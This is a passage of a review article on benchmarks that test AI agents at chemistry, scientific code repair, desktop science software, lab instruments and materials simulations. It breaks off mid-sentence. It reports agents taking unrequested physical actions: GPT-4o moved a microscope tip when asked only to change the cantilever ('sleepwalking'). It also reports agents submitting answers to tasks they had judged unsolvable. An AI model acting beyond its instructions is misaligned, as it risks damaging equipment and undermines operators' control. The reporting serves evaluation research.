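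Comparison with the reference caught this silent error. Other failures had little to do with chemistry. GLM-5.3 planned ten synthesis routes that all passed the grader's validity check, but it misplaced a bracket when retyping them into the answer, so the grader couldn't read the file. In a molecular dynamics task taken from another benchmark, MDArena, GLM-5.3-Flash detected that the periodic box had split the protein in two. It calculated the corrected values but submitted the uncorrected ones because it wrongly guessed that the benchmark's reference had been made without the correction.

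Agents also disregarded evidence against their first idea. GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might poison a catalyst, dismissed this as speculative and predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. For reactions that yielded less than 20%, only one of 140 predictions was within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. On seven design tasks that had no solution, agents still submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that the constraints could not all be met.

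### The same tasks without tools

Liu and colleagues then reran every model with all tool calls disabled. GLM-5.3's score fell from 0.545 to 0.239, and the average across the 14 models fell from 0.444 to 0.192. No model kept more than half its score. Some of the loss was automatic, since an agent that can't run an experiment must score 0 on the 50 optimization tasks, but those tasks are too few to explain much of it.

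The order of the models changed much less. A rank correlation measures this by comparing each model's place in the two lists:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. It equals 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the 14 published pairs of scores, the squared differences add up to 75.5, so ρ is 1 − 453/2,730, or about 0.83.

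This is consistent with the collapse in scores, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. If every model lost exactly half its score, ρ would be 1. Tools raised every model's score, and probably helped the better models for some of the same reasons that those models did better without tools. A model that knows more chemistry can guess answers more accurately and also choose more suitable calculations.

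But the correlation of 0.83 overstates how much of the ranking stayed the same. The seven best models with tools were also the seven best without them, though only by a margin of 0.001. The correlation drops to about 0.55 within the upper seven and about 0.1 within the lower seven. Gemma-4-26B went from ninth place to last. So the test without tools could separate strong models from weak ones, but it was a poor way to choose between two models of similar strength. The correlation is also uncertain because only fourteen models were tested, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95. And a score of 0.239 without tools doesn't indicate that the same model computes hydration energies and acidities correctly 80% of the time with them.

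### Repairing scientific code

In the chemistry tasks, the agent can trust that the program works, but researchers often can't, because scientific software can contain silent errors. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can fix such code. Its 119 tasks come from 98 public code repositories in 20 fields. The agent gets the program as it was before the fix, on average about 80,000 lines long, and the reference solution adds about 118 lines.

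One task concerns bedtools, a program that compares stretches of DNA. A sequencing read can match the genome in several separate blocks. To decide whether the read overlaps a gene enough, the program should add up the overlaps of all the blocks and compare the total with the threshold. If it applies the threshold to each block separately, it produces an incorrect list of matches that looks normal.

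The tasks fall into three groups. In 52, the agent repairs a known bug. In 49, it sees a scientific anomaly, such as a biased result, and has to find the cause. The other 18 require it to connect several parts of a program into a working whole.

Xu and colleagues give the agent some public tests for debugging and keep others private. The private tests run in a separate container after the agent submits its work. They change, for example, the data size, input order or boundary conditions, so an agent whose code works only on the visible example will usually fail them. A task counts as solved only if every private test passes.

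| Agent | Public tests passed | Private tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% |
| Codex, Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

The best and worst of the eight agents score almost the same on the public tests. A research group that accepted a repair because its own tests passed would often accept a wrong one. The agents rarely broke anything that already worked, and private tests that had passed before the repair still passed at least about 95% of the time.

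Xu and colleagues examined Opus 5's failures by hand and attributed 24 to a wrong scientific or mathematical idea and 21 to a repair that fixed one part of the program but not the other parts it affected. In 11 more, the repair worked for the visible case but not for other conditions governed by the same principle. Only 2 came from patching the symptom without looking for the cause.

They also tested whether scientific guidance helps. In 91 tasks, they could remove explanations of the relevant principles, equations, expected properties and suggested repair strategies while leaving the code, the goal and the visible symptoms in place. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 of these tasks with the guidance and 33 without it. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 21 with it and 15 without it.

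Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may gain more from guidance, and that a stronger model given an explanation can wrongly fix on it. They may be right, but the numbers are too small to establish this. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 8 tasks only with guidance and 12 only without it. If guidance made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 9 tasks only with guidance and 3 only without it, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. The test also doesn't measure the value of scientific knowledge itself, because removing an explanation from the task doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

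A larger project takes a different route to the same kind of task. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, turn 27 scientific programs into 64 environments for both training and testing agents. Most of their 2,812 tasks ask the agent to repair a defect that the builders planted on purpose, which is how they could make so many. The usual check accepts a computed value *c* if

$$|c - r| \le a + \rho|r|$$

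where *r* is the reference, ρ is now a relative tolerance and *a* is a fixed allowance. The allowance matters when the reference is close to zero, because 5% of almost nothing would leave no room for harmless rounding. Some simulations, such as turbulent flows, diverge from one another after the tiniest change, and no tolerance on individual values can then separate a good run from a bad one. For those, the grader compares quantities that should still agree, such as averages or totals that the physics conserves.

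On 85 hard tasks with a one-hour limit, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1%, Opus 5 64.6% and GPT-6 Astra 63.1%. Geng and colleagues ran Fable only once per task and don't treat their ranking of the three models as established. The tasks come from five programs, mostly for astrophysics, plasmas and the ocean, so they cover a much narrower range of science than SWE-bench Science.

### Operating desktop programs

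Some scientific software has no convenient command line. Pathologists use a mouse to mark up tissue images in QuPath, and chemists use one to draw molecules in ChemDraw. An agent that uses these programs through the screen receives a screenshot, responds with a click or typed text, and then receives another screenshot.

ScienceBoard, released in 2025, was the first benchmark to do this across several sciences. *SCIENCEBOARD* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 169 tasks in six areas, including molecular structure, maps and astronomy. The main technical problem was grading, because a screenshot is a poor record of what a program has done. Two pictures of the same protein can look different only because someone rotated it. So the researchers modified the programs, recompiling some of them, to let a grader read their internal state. If the task is to set a planetarium program to a certain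 date, the grader reads the program's date and compares it with the correct one.

The best AI result was 24.2%, which GPT-5 scored when it received a text description of the buttons and menus along with each screenshot. People scored 60.3%. With screenshots alone, GPT-5 scored 9.2% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 18.3%. The science was the same in both conditions, so much of GPT-5's difficulty must have been in finding its way around the screen.

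Results from September 2026 are much higher, though on different tasks. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) contains 146 tasks, including 43 in chemistry, 31 in physics and 26 in medicine. Besides QuPath and ChemDraw, the tasks use programs such as OpenFOAM for fluid dynamics and SAS for statistics. The agent sees the current screenshot and the previous five, and controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short pieces of code. In 122 of the tasks, it may also use a command line. Most tasks allow 100 steps. The grader checks only the files and program state the agent leaves behind, and gives partial credit for incomplete work.

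Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.7%, Opus 5 57.9% and GPT-6 Astra 57.4%. Chemistry was by far the hardest of the larger fields. Fable 5.1 scored about 44% there and Astra about 6%, although Astra led or tied for the lead in other fields. OpenAI's models often began a chemistry task by saving an empty template of the answer file, then ran out of steps before filling it in.

Running out of steps was the most common way to fail. Of 1,100 runs that fell short of full credit, 667 left no file to grade, and 613 of those had used all their steps. But this was mostly a problem for weaker models. Five of them left no file in 60% to 78% of their runs, compared with 1% to 25% for the four strongest models.

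In one run, Opus 5 delivered a file with the wrong contents. The task was to reconstruct a large ring-shaped molecule from a drawing, and Opus 5 misread the three-dimensional arrangement at one point. It spent most of 68 steps enlarging the image and mapping each atom, then checked its answer by converting the structure into other file formats and back. The results all agreed because every conversion kept the mistake. The chemical formula and bonds were right, but the molecule was still the wrong one, so the run scored 0. The agent would have had to go back to the drawing to catch the error.

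*OSWorld-Science* also includes a small experiment on the harness. On 23 QuPath tasks, Opus 5's score rose from 35% with only the latest screenshot to 57% with the last ten. Each setting had one run per task, and the differences were not statistically significant. Runs were also shorter with more screenshots, which makes sense because an agent that can't see what it has just tried is likely to try it again.

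### Instruments, recorded and live

A live instrument is the hardest tool to build a benchmark around, because it can't be copied and a bad command can damage it. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead built virtual instruments for 37 condensed-matter physics tasks, using data that physicists had recorded in the laboratory. The agent controls these instruments through QCoDeS, a Python library that laboratories use to run real equipment. If the agent sets a voltage and magnetic field that the physicists also used, the virtual instrument returns the value they measured. It interpolates for settings in between, so halfway between two voltages with recorded signals of 2.0 and 3.0, it returns about 2.5.

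In one task, the agent has to find the temperature at which a thin material becomes superconducting. It sweeps the current at several temperatures and records the voltage, which rises as a power of the current. The transition is at the temperature where the exponent equals 3. The agent has to choose sensible sweeps, fit a curve at each temperature and know what the exponent means. The benchmark blocks direct access to the file of recorded data so that the agent has to use the instrument.

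Ten combinations of model and harness attempted every task five times, for 1,850 runs, and a language model graded the runs against rubrics that experts had checked. The agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements, but only 28% to 46% of those for analyzing them. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the credit the agents lost.

The agents could run an experiment, and they could do considerably more of the physics than their first analysis scores suggested. Cai and colleagues tested this by giving nine of the ten agents the reference data in a file and asking only for the analysis. Opus 4.6 went from meeting 46% of the analysis criteria to 79%, and GPT-5.3-Codex at its highest effort setting went from 44% to 81%. On average, the change closed about two thirds of the gap. It is less clear what had held the agents back, because the test changed two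 things at once. The agents no longer had to manage a long session with the instruments, and they no longer depended on data they had collected themselves, which may have been incomplete.

The high measurement scores also overstate experimental skill, much of which lies in choosing which measurements to take and taking them carefully. The virtual instruments don't drift, and they don't simulate hysteresis, where a material's response depends on what was done to it before, as it does in many materials. An agent that sweeps a magnetic field too quickly or doesn't wait for the temperature to settle still gets a clean reading. There is also no penalty for taking more measurements, so agents have no incentive to choose the few most useful ones.

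AILA works with a live atomic force microscope. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 tasks for it and ran each three times with each of four models. They describe every task as requiring physical execution, though only 66 use the part of the system that controls the microscope. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 65% of the tasks. It got 88% on tasks that needed only the instrument's documentation and 33% on tasks that needed only analysis. Results with the virtual instruments followed the same pattern, but only 14 of the tasks here were pure analysis, and all four models are now far out of date.

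Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on written questions about materials science but did worse than GPT-4o on the microscope tasks. Mandal and colleagues conclude that skill at answering questions doesn't predict skill in the laboratory, but one reversal between two models is weak evidence for that. Claude's most common error was also specific to AILA, which splits the work between one agent that runs the microscope and another that handles the data. In 28% of its attempts, Claude passed the job to the wrong agent. Claude got similar results in a second framework, so AILA's design is less likely to be the whole explanation.

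The live tests also revealed a problem that checking only the final answer would miss. When GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, the small arm that carries the microscope's tip, it also moved the tip. It also took unrequested actions when asked to take an image and calculate friction. Mandal and colleagues call this *sleepwalking*. GPT-4o breached instructions, in this way or others, in 5.7% of its attempts. A virtual microscope could record the same unrequested movement, but on a real one the tip can hit the sample. The researchers therefore withheld the documentation for laser alignment, factory calibration and other operations in which a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument, and left those operations to trained people.

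## The case for cheaper substitutes

Recorded measurements allowed Cai and colleagues to run 1,850 tests on instruments that no laboratory could have lent out for so long. Large simulations raise the same problem. If a simulation takes 100 core-hours, equivalent to 100 processor cores running for an hour, then testing ten agents three times each on that one task takes at least 3,000 core-hours. The benchmark's builders can choose smaller simulations, test fewer agents or allow only one attempt, but then the benchmark covers less of science or gives less reliable scores.

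Real research is also hard to use as a controlled experiment. When an agent fails, it is often unclear whether it collected the wrong data or misinterpreted the right data. If it succeeds, it may have seen the answer in a published paper during training. The builders of an artificial world write its laws, so they know exactly how it works, can change one feature at a time, and can generate new problems whose answers nobody has published.

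Researchers who prefer substitutes need to show only that a substitute accurately measures part of scientific work, and that agents that do better on it also do better at real scientific work. They don't have to show that a game is as good a test as GROMACS.

### Artificial worlds

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is set in a settlement on a fictional Planet X, laid out on a grid of 32 by 32 tiles. An agent receives a text description of nearby objects and chooses among 14 actions, such as picking something up, opening a door or using an instrument on a sample. The 120 tasks cover eight themes at three levels of difficulty, with five variations at each level.

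In the Reactor Lab theme, the agent has to tune a reactor to the resonance frequencies of some crystals. The frequency depends on one of five properties, such as density or temperature, and the agent has to find out which by measuring crystals whose frequencies it already knows. In one variation, the rule is

$$f = 96d + 102$$

where *f* is the frequency and *d* is the reading on a density meter. Two known crystals are enough to work out both constants. A crystal with a reading of 5 then needs a frequency of 582. The constants change from one variation to the next, so remembering them doesn't help.

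Each task has three scores, which measure whether the agent completed the task, how many of the relevant steps it took, and whether a grader finds the correct explanation in its notes.

Eleven scientists with a master's degree or PhD completed 66% of the normal and hard tasks on average. Three agents built on GPT-4o completed between 8% and 23%, depending on the agent and the difficulty. GPT-4o is now far out of date, so the gap is weak evidence about current agents, but the results still show why it is useful to score completion and explanation separately. No agent completed any Reactor Lab task, yet one earned 40% of the explanation points on the easy version. On the normal version of a plant-growing task, the same agent succeeded 60% of the time without ever stating the correct rule.

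The human results show why the explanation score matters. In the hardest archaeology task, the player has to mark the oldest of three undated artifacts. The scientists succeeded 36% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and earned only 9% of the explanation points.

DiscoveryWorld also tests some abilities that have little to do with science. In separate tests of basic skills, the agents found their way to a particular room in a house at most one time in five. In the main tasks, Jansen and colleagues let the agents teleport to important places to reduce this problem. They also acknowledge that an agent that does well in such a simplified world may not make discoveries in the real one. Although the simulated world costs almost nothing to run, one pass through all 120 tasks cost $3,000 to $10,000, because a hard task can take 1,000 steps, each with at least one call to the model.

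Newer artificial worlds deal with some of these weaknesses. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) accepts a level of difficulty only after testing scripted players on 64 versions of it. A player that reasons correctly must succeed at least 75% of the time, the best strategy that skips the reasoning at most 25%, and known shortcuts at most 35%. The archaeology task would probably fail that test, since a guess is right one time in three.

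*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) generates each world as a small program from a secret random seed. In one world, the agent can measure two populations over time and control a supply of nutrients. It has to discover two hidden resources, each of which feeds one population and is used up by the other. The agent runs experiments within a fixed budget and proposes equations. Its score depends on how well the equations predict experiments it has never seen. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models each solved between 17 and 24.

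Because Ji and colleagues knew the true equations, they could find out why agents failed. They fitted those equations, with only the coefficients unknown, to the data each failing agent had collected. In 268 of 490 failures, the fitted equations passed the hidden tests, which showed that the agent had enough data but had settled on the wrong equations. Benchmarks built on real research can rarely separate failures caused by insufficient data from those caused by wrong equations so cleanly.

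This control leaves domain knowledge largely untested. In most of its domains, Unsatz discards any world whose equations match a named scientific law, so an agent will find little it recognizes. Lorup likewise treats the 15 central worlds in his suite as tests of experimental reasoning rather than of domain science. An agent that did well in either could still choose a basis set that doesn't suit hydroxide, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in Crucible, because these worlds don't require that kind of knowledge.

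### A prepared set of scientific tools

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents real but small scientific calculations. It turns established libraries such as RDKit into 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each tool specifies the types of its input and output. An agent that leaves something out gets an error message and can try again.

The accompanying test, SciAgentBench, has 259 tasks. Shen and colleagues started with about 5,000 questions from five existing benchmarks and discarded those that four leading models answered correctly more than half the time on average. They kept one of the remaining questions only if someone could work through it from start to finish with the tools.

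In one example, the agent has to pick the best "rod-shaped" molecule from four candidates by minimizing

$$S = 100A + 10E$$

where *A* is the molecule's asphericity and *E* its eccentricity. The agent converts the names into structures, forgets a parameter, corrects the call and chooses acenaphthylene, with a score of 34.9. But both quantities rise as a molecule gets longer and thinner, so the lowest score goes to the candidate that is least like a rod. The task tests whether an agent can chain tools together and apply a formula. It doesn't test whether the agent notices that the formula is the wrong way round.

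GPT-5 scored highest, solving 41.3% of the tasks. It solved 58.8% of those needing up to three steps and 34.6% of those needing eight or more. Without tools, it still solved 32.3% overall. The average across all the models tested fell only from 28.3% to 23.3% without tools, whereas in Crucible no model kept more than half its score. The tasks began as exam questions, so a model can often answer them by reasoning alone. A high score is therefore only modest evidence that it can use the tools.

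SciAgentGym has a clearer advantage for training models. Shen and colleagues generated 11,074 examples of tool use, some of which included a mistake and its correction, and used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Its score rose from 23.4% to 30.1%, while a model almost 30 times its size scored 23.9%. Generating that many examples would be impractical if each one needed a day of simulation.

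### Leave it out, rerun it or precompute it

Builders who want to keep the content of real research have to decide what to do about the expensive calculations in it. Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026), in *CompMat-Bench*, distinguish three approaches:

- **Exclusion** leaves expensive calculations out. CORE-Bench did this by accepting only fast code. Each attempt is cheap, but the benchmark can't cover research that depends on heavy computing.
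- **Rerunning** repeats the calculation in every attempt, as MDGYM does. Another materials benchmark, AutoMat, allows up to 96 cores for 72 hours per run, and SimulCost, in which agents tune physics solvers, also pays for the simulation each time.
- **Precomputation** pays for the calculation only once. Builders can run it themselves or use public data, as gwBenchmarks does with simulations of gravitational waves.

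If the simulation costs *C*, the agent's other computing costs *c* and there are *n* attempts, then

$$\text{cost of rerunning} = n(C + c), \qquad \text{cost of precomputing} = C + nc$$

If each attempt at a task needs a 100-core-hour simulation and one core-hour of other computing, rerunning the simulation for each of 30 attempts takes 3,030 core-hours in total, while precomputing it once takes 130. The gap widens with each new model tested.

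MDArena, by Anand and colleagues (2026), applies the third approach to molecular dynamics. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (2026) describes its tasks as drawn from real biomolecular research projects and focused on preparing the system and analyzing the output. According to Zhang and colleagues, MDArena tests the stages before and after a simulation because the simulation is random and has no single correct result. For example, a protein may change shape in one valid run but not in another.

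Some simulations can be graded despite their randomness. MDGYM compares averages, which its human experts could mostly reproduce. That works for the density of a simple liquid, which settles quickly. It would work much less well for a rare event, such as a drug leaving its binding site, because a reliable average might need a far longer simulation than a test can allow. MDArena's choice therefore makes more sense for proteins than it would for a simple liquid like argon.

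Agents can still make serious mistakes in the remaining stages, as GLM-5.3-Flash did with the split protein. But if the builders supply only simulations that have run for long enough, an agent that never checks for this will lose no points.

### How CompMat-Bench works

CompMat-Bench takes precomputation furthest and also tests what precomputation leaves out. Its 94 tasks come from 15 published studies in computational materials science. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,912 articles published in four journals between January and March 2026. They used fixed criteria to narrow these to 72, picked 14 of those by hand, and added an earlier study they had used as a pilot.

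The researchers chose recent studies so that models would be less likely to have seen the results in training. Scores did not differ clearly between the earlier and later halves of the tasks, but this is a weak check because almost all the studies appeared within the same three months. The reference answers give better protection because they come from the researchers' own reproduction of each study, whose results sometimes differ from the published values.

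Of the 65 research steps selected from the studies, 30 need a computing cluster. For these, the agent usually prepares the simulation's input files and analyzes the stored output as two separate tasks. The other 35 run within minutes, so the agent does the whole calculation.

A program reads the input files that an agent writes, without running them, and works out what each important setting would be, including any that the agent left at the software's default. The benchmark has 1,191 checks of this and other kinds.

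| Kind of check | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 696 | A computed value is within 10% of the reference |
| Physical equivalence | 192 | A crystal counts as the same if the agent has only shifted it sideways |
| Decisive setting | 184 | The input for a magnetic material lets electron spins differ |
| Exact match | 105 | A count or a sign is correct |
| Other | 14 | The file follows a required order |

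An agent passes a task only if it passes every check, and the median task has 12. If an agent passed each check 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass only about 69% of tasks with 12 checks.

One of the studies concerns chromium nitride, or CrN. In this material, neighboring chromium atoms act like tiny magnets that point in opposite directions. If one of them tilts, the disturbance travels through the crystal as a wave, called a *magnon*. The benchmark divides the calculation into three stages:

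1. Set up a density functional theory calculation of the electrons.
2. Use its output to derive the exchange constants, which describe how strongly pairs of atomic magnets interact.
3. Use those constants to calculate the magnon energies, including the difference between two kinds of magnon at a certain wavelength.

The reference answer for that difference is 6.1272 millielectronvolts. With a tolerance of 10%, the grader accepts anything from about 5.51 to 6.74.

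When the stages are single tasks, the agent starts each one from correct stored results, so a mistake in stage 1 can't affect stage 3. In the *workflow* version, the agent gets only the initial inputs, runs all three stages itself and has to reach the correct final values. The benchmark has eight workflows, each with three or four stages. The agent has five hours and a 128-core machine for each workflow.

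Zhang and colleagues also varied how much help the agent gets. The full instructions for stage 3 list the two mathematical techniques that turn exchange constants into magnon energies. The reduced instructions omit them, so the agent has to know or work out which ones to use. Both versions use the same grader. Only 52 of the 94 single tasks have a separate reduced version, because the other 42 contained no such help.

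The two kinds of task and two levels of guidance combine to give four conditions. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed for the seven models tested in all four. Each workflow column covers 24 attempts, three at each of the eight workflows.

| Model | All 94 single tasks, full guidance | The 52 tasks with two versions, full guidance | The same 52 tasks, reduced guidance | Workflows, full guidance | Workflows, reduced guidance |
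|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 96% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 88% | 88% | 92% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 90% | 83% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68% | 62% | 60% | 54% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 66% | 65% | 60% | 67% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66% | 63% | 54% | 42% | 50% |

Neither difficulty by itself had much effect on the three strongest models. Together, these models failed 2 of 72 workflow attempts with full guidance and 12 with reduced guidance. The combination is harder because the agent has to plan the whole calculation as well as carry it out.

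### Predicting workflow results from single tasks

The models ranked almost the same on single tasks as on workflows. The rank correlation was 0.93 with full guidance and 0.92 with reduced guidance. For a typical model, the 94 single tasks took about 75 core-hours in total, or about 2% of the roughly 3,300 that the 24 workflow attempts took, not counting the computing needed once to produce the stored simulations.

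This is the best evidence so far that a substitute can stand in for the full calculation, but it has several weaknesses. A correlation of 0.93 from seven models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.99. Much of the correlation comes from one large gap between the top four models, which passed at least 89% of the single tasks, and the bottom three, which passed at most 68%. Within the bottom three, single-task scores did not usefully predict the workflow ranking. With only eight workflows, choosing a few different studies could also have changed that ranking.

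The single tasks also had an unusual advantage as predictors, because they mostly test the same steps of the same studies as the workflows. The result shows that agents that can do the steps separately tend to be better at doing them in sequence, but it is weaker evidence that a test that needs little compute would predict performance on a study it doesn't cover. The comparison also excluded the longest simulations, since every workflow had to finish within five hours. The total of 3,300 core-hours is about 26 hours on one of the 128-core machines. Simulations that take days are the main reason for precomputation, and nobody has checked whether the single tasks predict how agents would handle them.

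Even if single tasks and workflows ranked the models identically, the scores could still differ. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all passed between 66% and 68% of the single tasks, but on workflows with the same guidance they passed 54%, 67% and 42%, respectively. With reduced guidance, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 83% of single tasks and GLM-5.3 passed 60%, but both passed 54% of the workflow attempts. A laboratory deciding whether to trust an agent with a whole calculation needs to know how often it will succeed, and the single-task score is a poor guide to that.

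Some of the difference comes from speed. Of Qwen3.8-Max's 27 failed workflow attempts, 23 ran out of time. The one-hour limit on single tasks can also distort scores. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 59 of the 94 tasks, the fewest of the nine models tested, but passed 86 when Zhang and colleagues gave it two and a half hours for the 34 it hadn't finished. They didn't run it on the workflows, so the correlations don't include it.

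### Errors that appear only when nobody runs the code

Zhang and colleagues examined the failures of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in detail. The three models made 18 software errors, such as writing an input that the program can't read, all in tasks where the agent prepared input files but did not run the simulation. In a workflow, the program would reject such a file and the agent could correct it. Two other models still made three software errors in workflows.

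One task asks for the LAMMPS input for two stacked atomic layers containing six types of atom. One line of the input needs six element names, one for each type. The manual's example has only two types, and the agents gave only two names. The three models made this mistake in all 15 repeated attempts. LAMMPS was installed in the container, so a short trial run might have exposed the problem.

Preparing inputs was the hardest kind of task for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of the input tasks but 92% of the workflow attempts with full guidance. Precomputation can therefore make an agent look worse than it is, because it penalizes mistakes the agent would have fixed after one error message.

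Starting an agent from a correct stored result can also make it look better, because it skips steps it might get wrong. In the CrN workflow, nine of 15 failed attempts went wrong at a step that describes the electrons as compact clouds around the atoms. The program prints how far each cloud spreads. In successful attempts, the spread was 25 to 28 square ångströms, but in most of these nine it was 105 to 215, and in the rest the calculation didn't settle. The agents carried on despite these warning signs in their own output, and the exchange constants were wrong by as much as 116%.

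Checking input files catches some silent errors. All the agents in the detailed comparison left out a correction for the weak attraction between two atomic layers, and a program would have accepted the input without reporting an error. But the mix of failures differed between single tasks and workflows. In single tasks, the three models' scientific errors were about as common as their mistakes in software use or file format (42 and 44 of 90 failures). In workflows, 38 of 50 failures were scientific, and almost all the others were attempts that ran out of time. A developer who used only the single tasks to decide what to improve would spend too much effort on file formats.

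The single tasks are also becoming too easy for the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92 of the 94, GPT-6.1 Sol 91 and Gemini 4 Argon 90, and chance could easily produce differences that small. Workflows with full guidance are too easy as well, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon passed all 24 attempts. Both failed three attempts at workflows with reduced guidance, so the best models still have real trouble only when they have to run everything. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested Astra under that condition.

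## Where simple scores failed to predict results in simulation

Before researchers began testing agents, they were already asking whether a simple score predicts performance in a real simulation. They had built machine-learning models that predict the forces on atoms or propose new molecules, and had usually ranked them by scores that take seconds to compute. The ranking often changed when people ran the simulations. In CompMat-Bench, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that single tasks ranked agents in nearly the same order as full workflows. The older cases help explain when a simpler test can stand in for a fuller one.

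### How a learned force field can fail

A learned force field replaces the usual energy formula with a neural network. Researchers usually calculate the energy and forces for thousands of arrangements of atoms with an expensive quantum method, such as density functional theory, and train the network to reproduce them. In most designs, the network predicts the energy *Ê*, and the force on each atom is the downhill slope of that energy:

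$$\mathbf{F}_i = -\frac{\partial \hat{E}}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}$$

where **r**<sub>i</sub> is the position of atom *i*. The simulation program gets new forces from the network at every time step, perhaps a million times in one run.

The usual test holds out some of the reference arrangements and averages the difference between the network's predicted forces and the correct ones. These test arrangements resemble the training data, but in a simulation the network's own forces determine where the atoms go next. A small error can push them into a slightly unfamiliar arrangement, where the next error may be larger, and so on until two atoms overlap or a molecule flies apart.

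An average can also hide rare but large errors. Suppose one force in 100,000 is wrong by 10,000 millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å), enough to accelerate a hydrogen atom to several times its normal speed in one femtosecond. This adds only 0.1 meV/Å to the average error. But in a simulation of 64 water molecules, which has 192 atoms, such an error would occur about once every 520 steps.

### Nine force fields in simulated water

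Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, trained nine force fields and used them to simulate small organic molecules, liquid water, a small peptide and LiPS, a solid that conducts lithium ions. For water, they ran five 500-picosecond simulations with each force field. They counted a run as unstable once the distances between atoms strayed far outside the realistic range, and calculated the self-diffusion coefficient from runs that stayed stable for at least 100 picoseconds. The correct value was 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second.

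| Force field | Average force error (meV/Å) | Average time before instability (ps, maximum 500) | Error in diffusion coefficient (10⁻⁹ m²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | – |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | – |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | – |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.18 |
| PaiNN | 5.1 | 12 | – |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 | 1.90 |
| ForceNet | 10.9 | 7 | – |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 2.23 |

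In the water simulations, the three force fields with the smallest force errors all failed within about 30 picoseconds on average. SphereNet had the largest force error and finished every run, but the error in its diffusion coefficient was almost as large as the correct value. NequIP did well on every measure. The rank correlation between low force error and stability in this table is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models, so choosing a force field by its force error would have been no better for stability than choosing at random.

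Shortening the time step did not make GemNet-T more stable, and training on 90,000 reference arrangements instead of 10,000 did not stabilize DimeNet or either GemNet model. In the collapses that Fu and colleagues traced, a local error appeared very soon before the forces became extreme.

Force error predicted simulation results much better for LiPS. Most of the force fields ran for the full 50 picoseconds, and among the seven that produced a diffusion coefficient, the rank correlation between force error and diffusion error was about 0.88. Fu and colleagues note that this solid changes more slowly than water or a flexible molecule, so a simulation is probably less likely to drift away from the training data. Although force error ranked the force fields well, even the best one's diffusion coefficient was off by 18%.

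### Force-field tests in 2025

Newer force fields have since replaced those nine models. They train on millions of quantum calculations and cover much of the periodic table, and developers often compare them on Matbench Discovery, a leaderboard for predicting which crystals are stable. *MLIP Arena* (2025) tested several of them with simulations and simple physical checks, and found a similar mismatch between scores and results.

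One check moves two identical atoms together and apart. Many of the models that ranked highest on Matbench Discovery did badly on it, probably because each atom in a crystal has many neighbours, and errors in the separate interactions can cancel out. Another test simulates hydrogen and oxygen burning at 3,000 kelvin to form water. The models' performance on this reaction was unrelated to their accuracy on crystals.

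*MLIP Arena* also provides evidence that errors can compound during a simulation. Some newer models predict forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of a predicted energy. This is faster, but the total energy of the simulated atoms can then change when it should stay constant. In runs of 5 picoseconds, these models violated energy conservation more as the atoms moved into arrangements unlike the training data, and the runs kept moving further from that data. Models that calculate forces from the energy showed little of this behavior.

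A simulation can pass an easy stability test and still contain errors the test doesn't detect. *MLIP Arena* heats and compresses materials to extremes, but counts a step as valid if the atoms still exist and their energy is finite. *MLIPAudit* (2025) tests the stability of large biological molecules for 100 picoseconds at 300 kelvin, checking for sudden temperature spikes and drifting hydrogen atoms. In Fu and colleagues' water simulations, SchNet stayed stable for more than twice that long on average, yet its diffusion coefficient was off by 1.90 from a reference value of 2.3.

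### A score that rewards long chains

Force-field developers wanted a low force error, but few searched for the strangest arrangement of atoms that would produce one. Molecule generators do something close to such a search. A generator proposes molecules, a scoring function rates them, and the generator proposes more like the best ones. If the scoring function has a flaw, the generator is likely to find molecules that score well because of it.

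For years, one of the standard scores was penalized logP, which *Augmenting Genetic Algorithms with Deep Neural Networks for Exploring the Chemical Space* (2019) writes as

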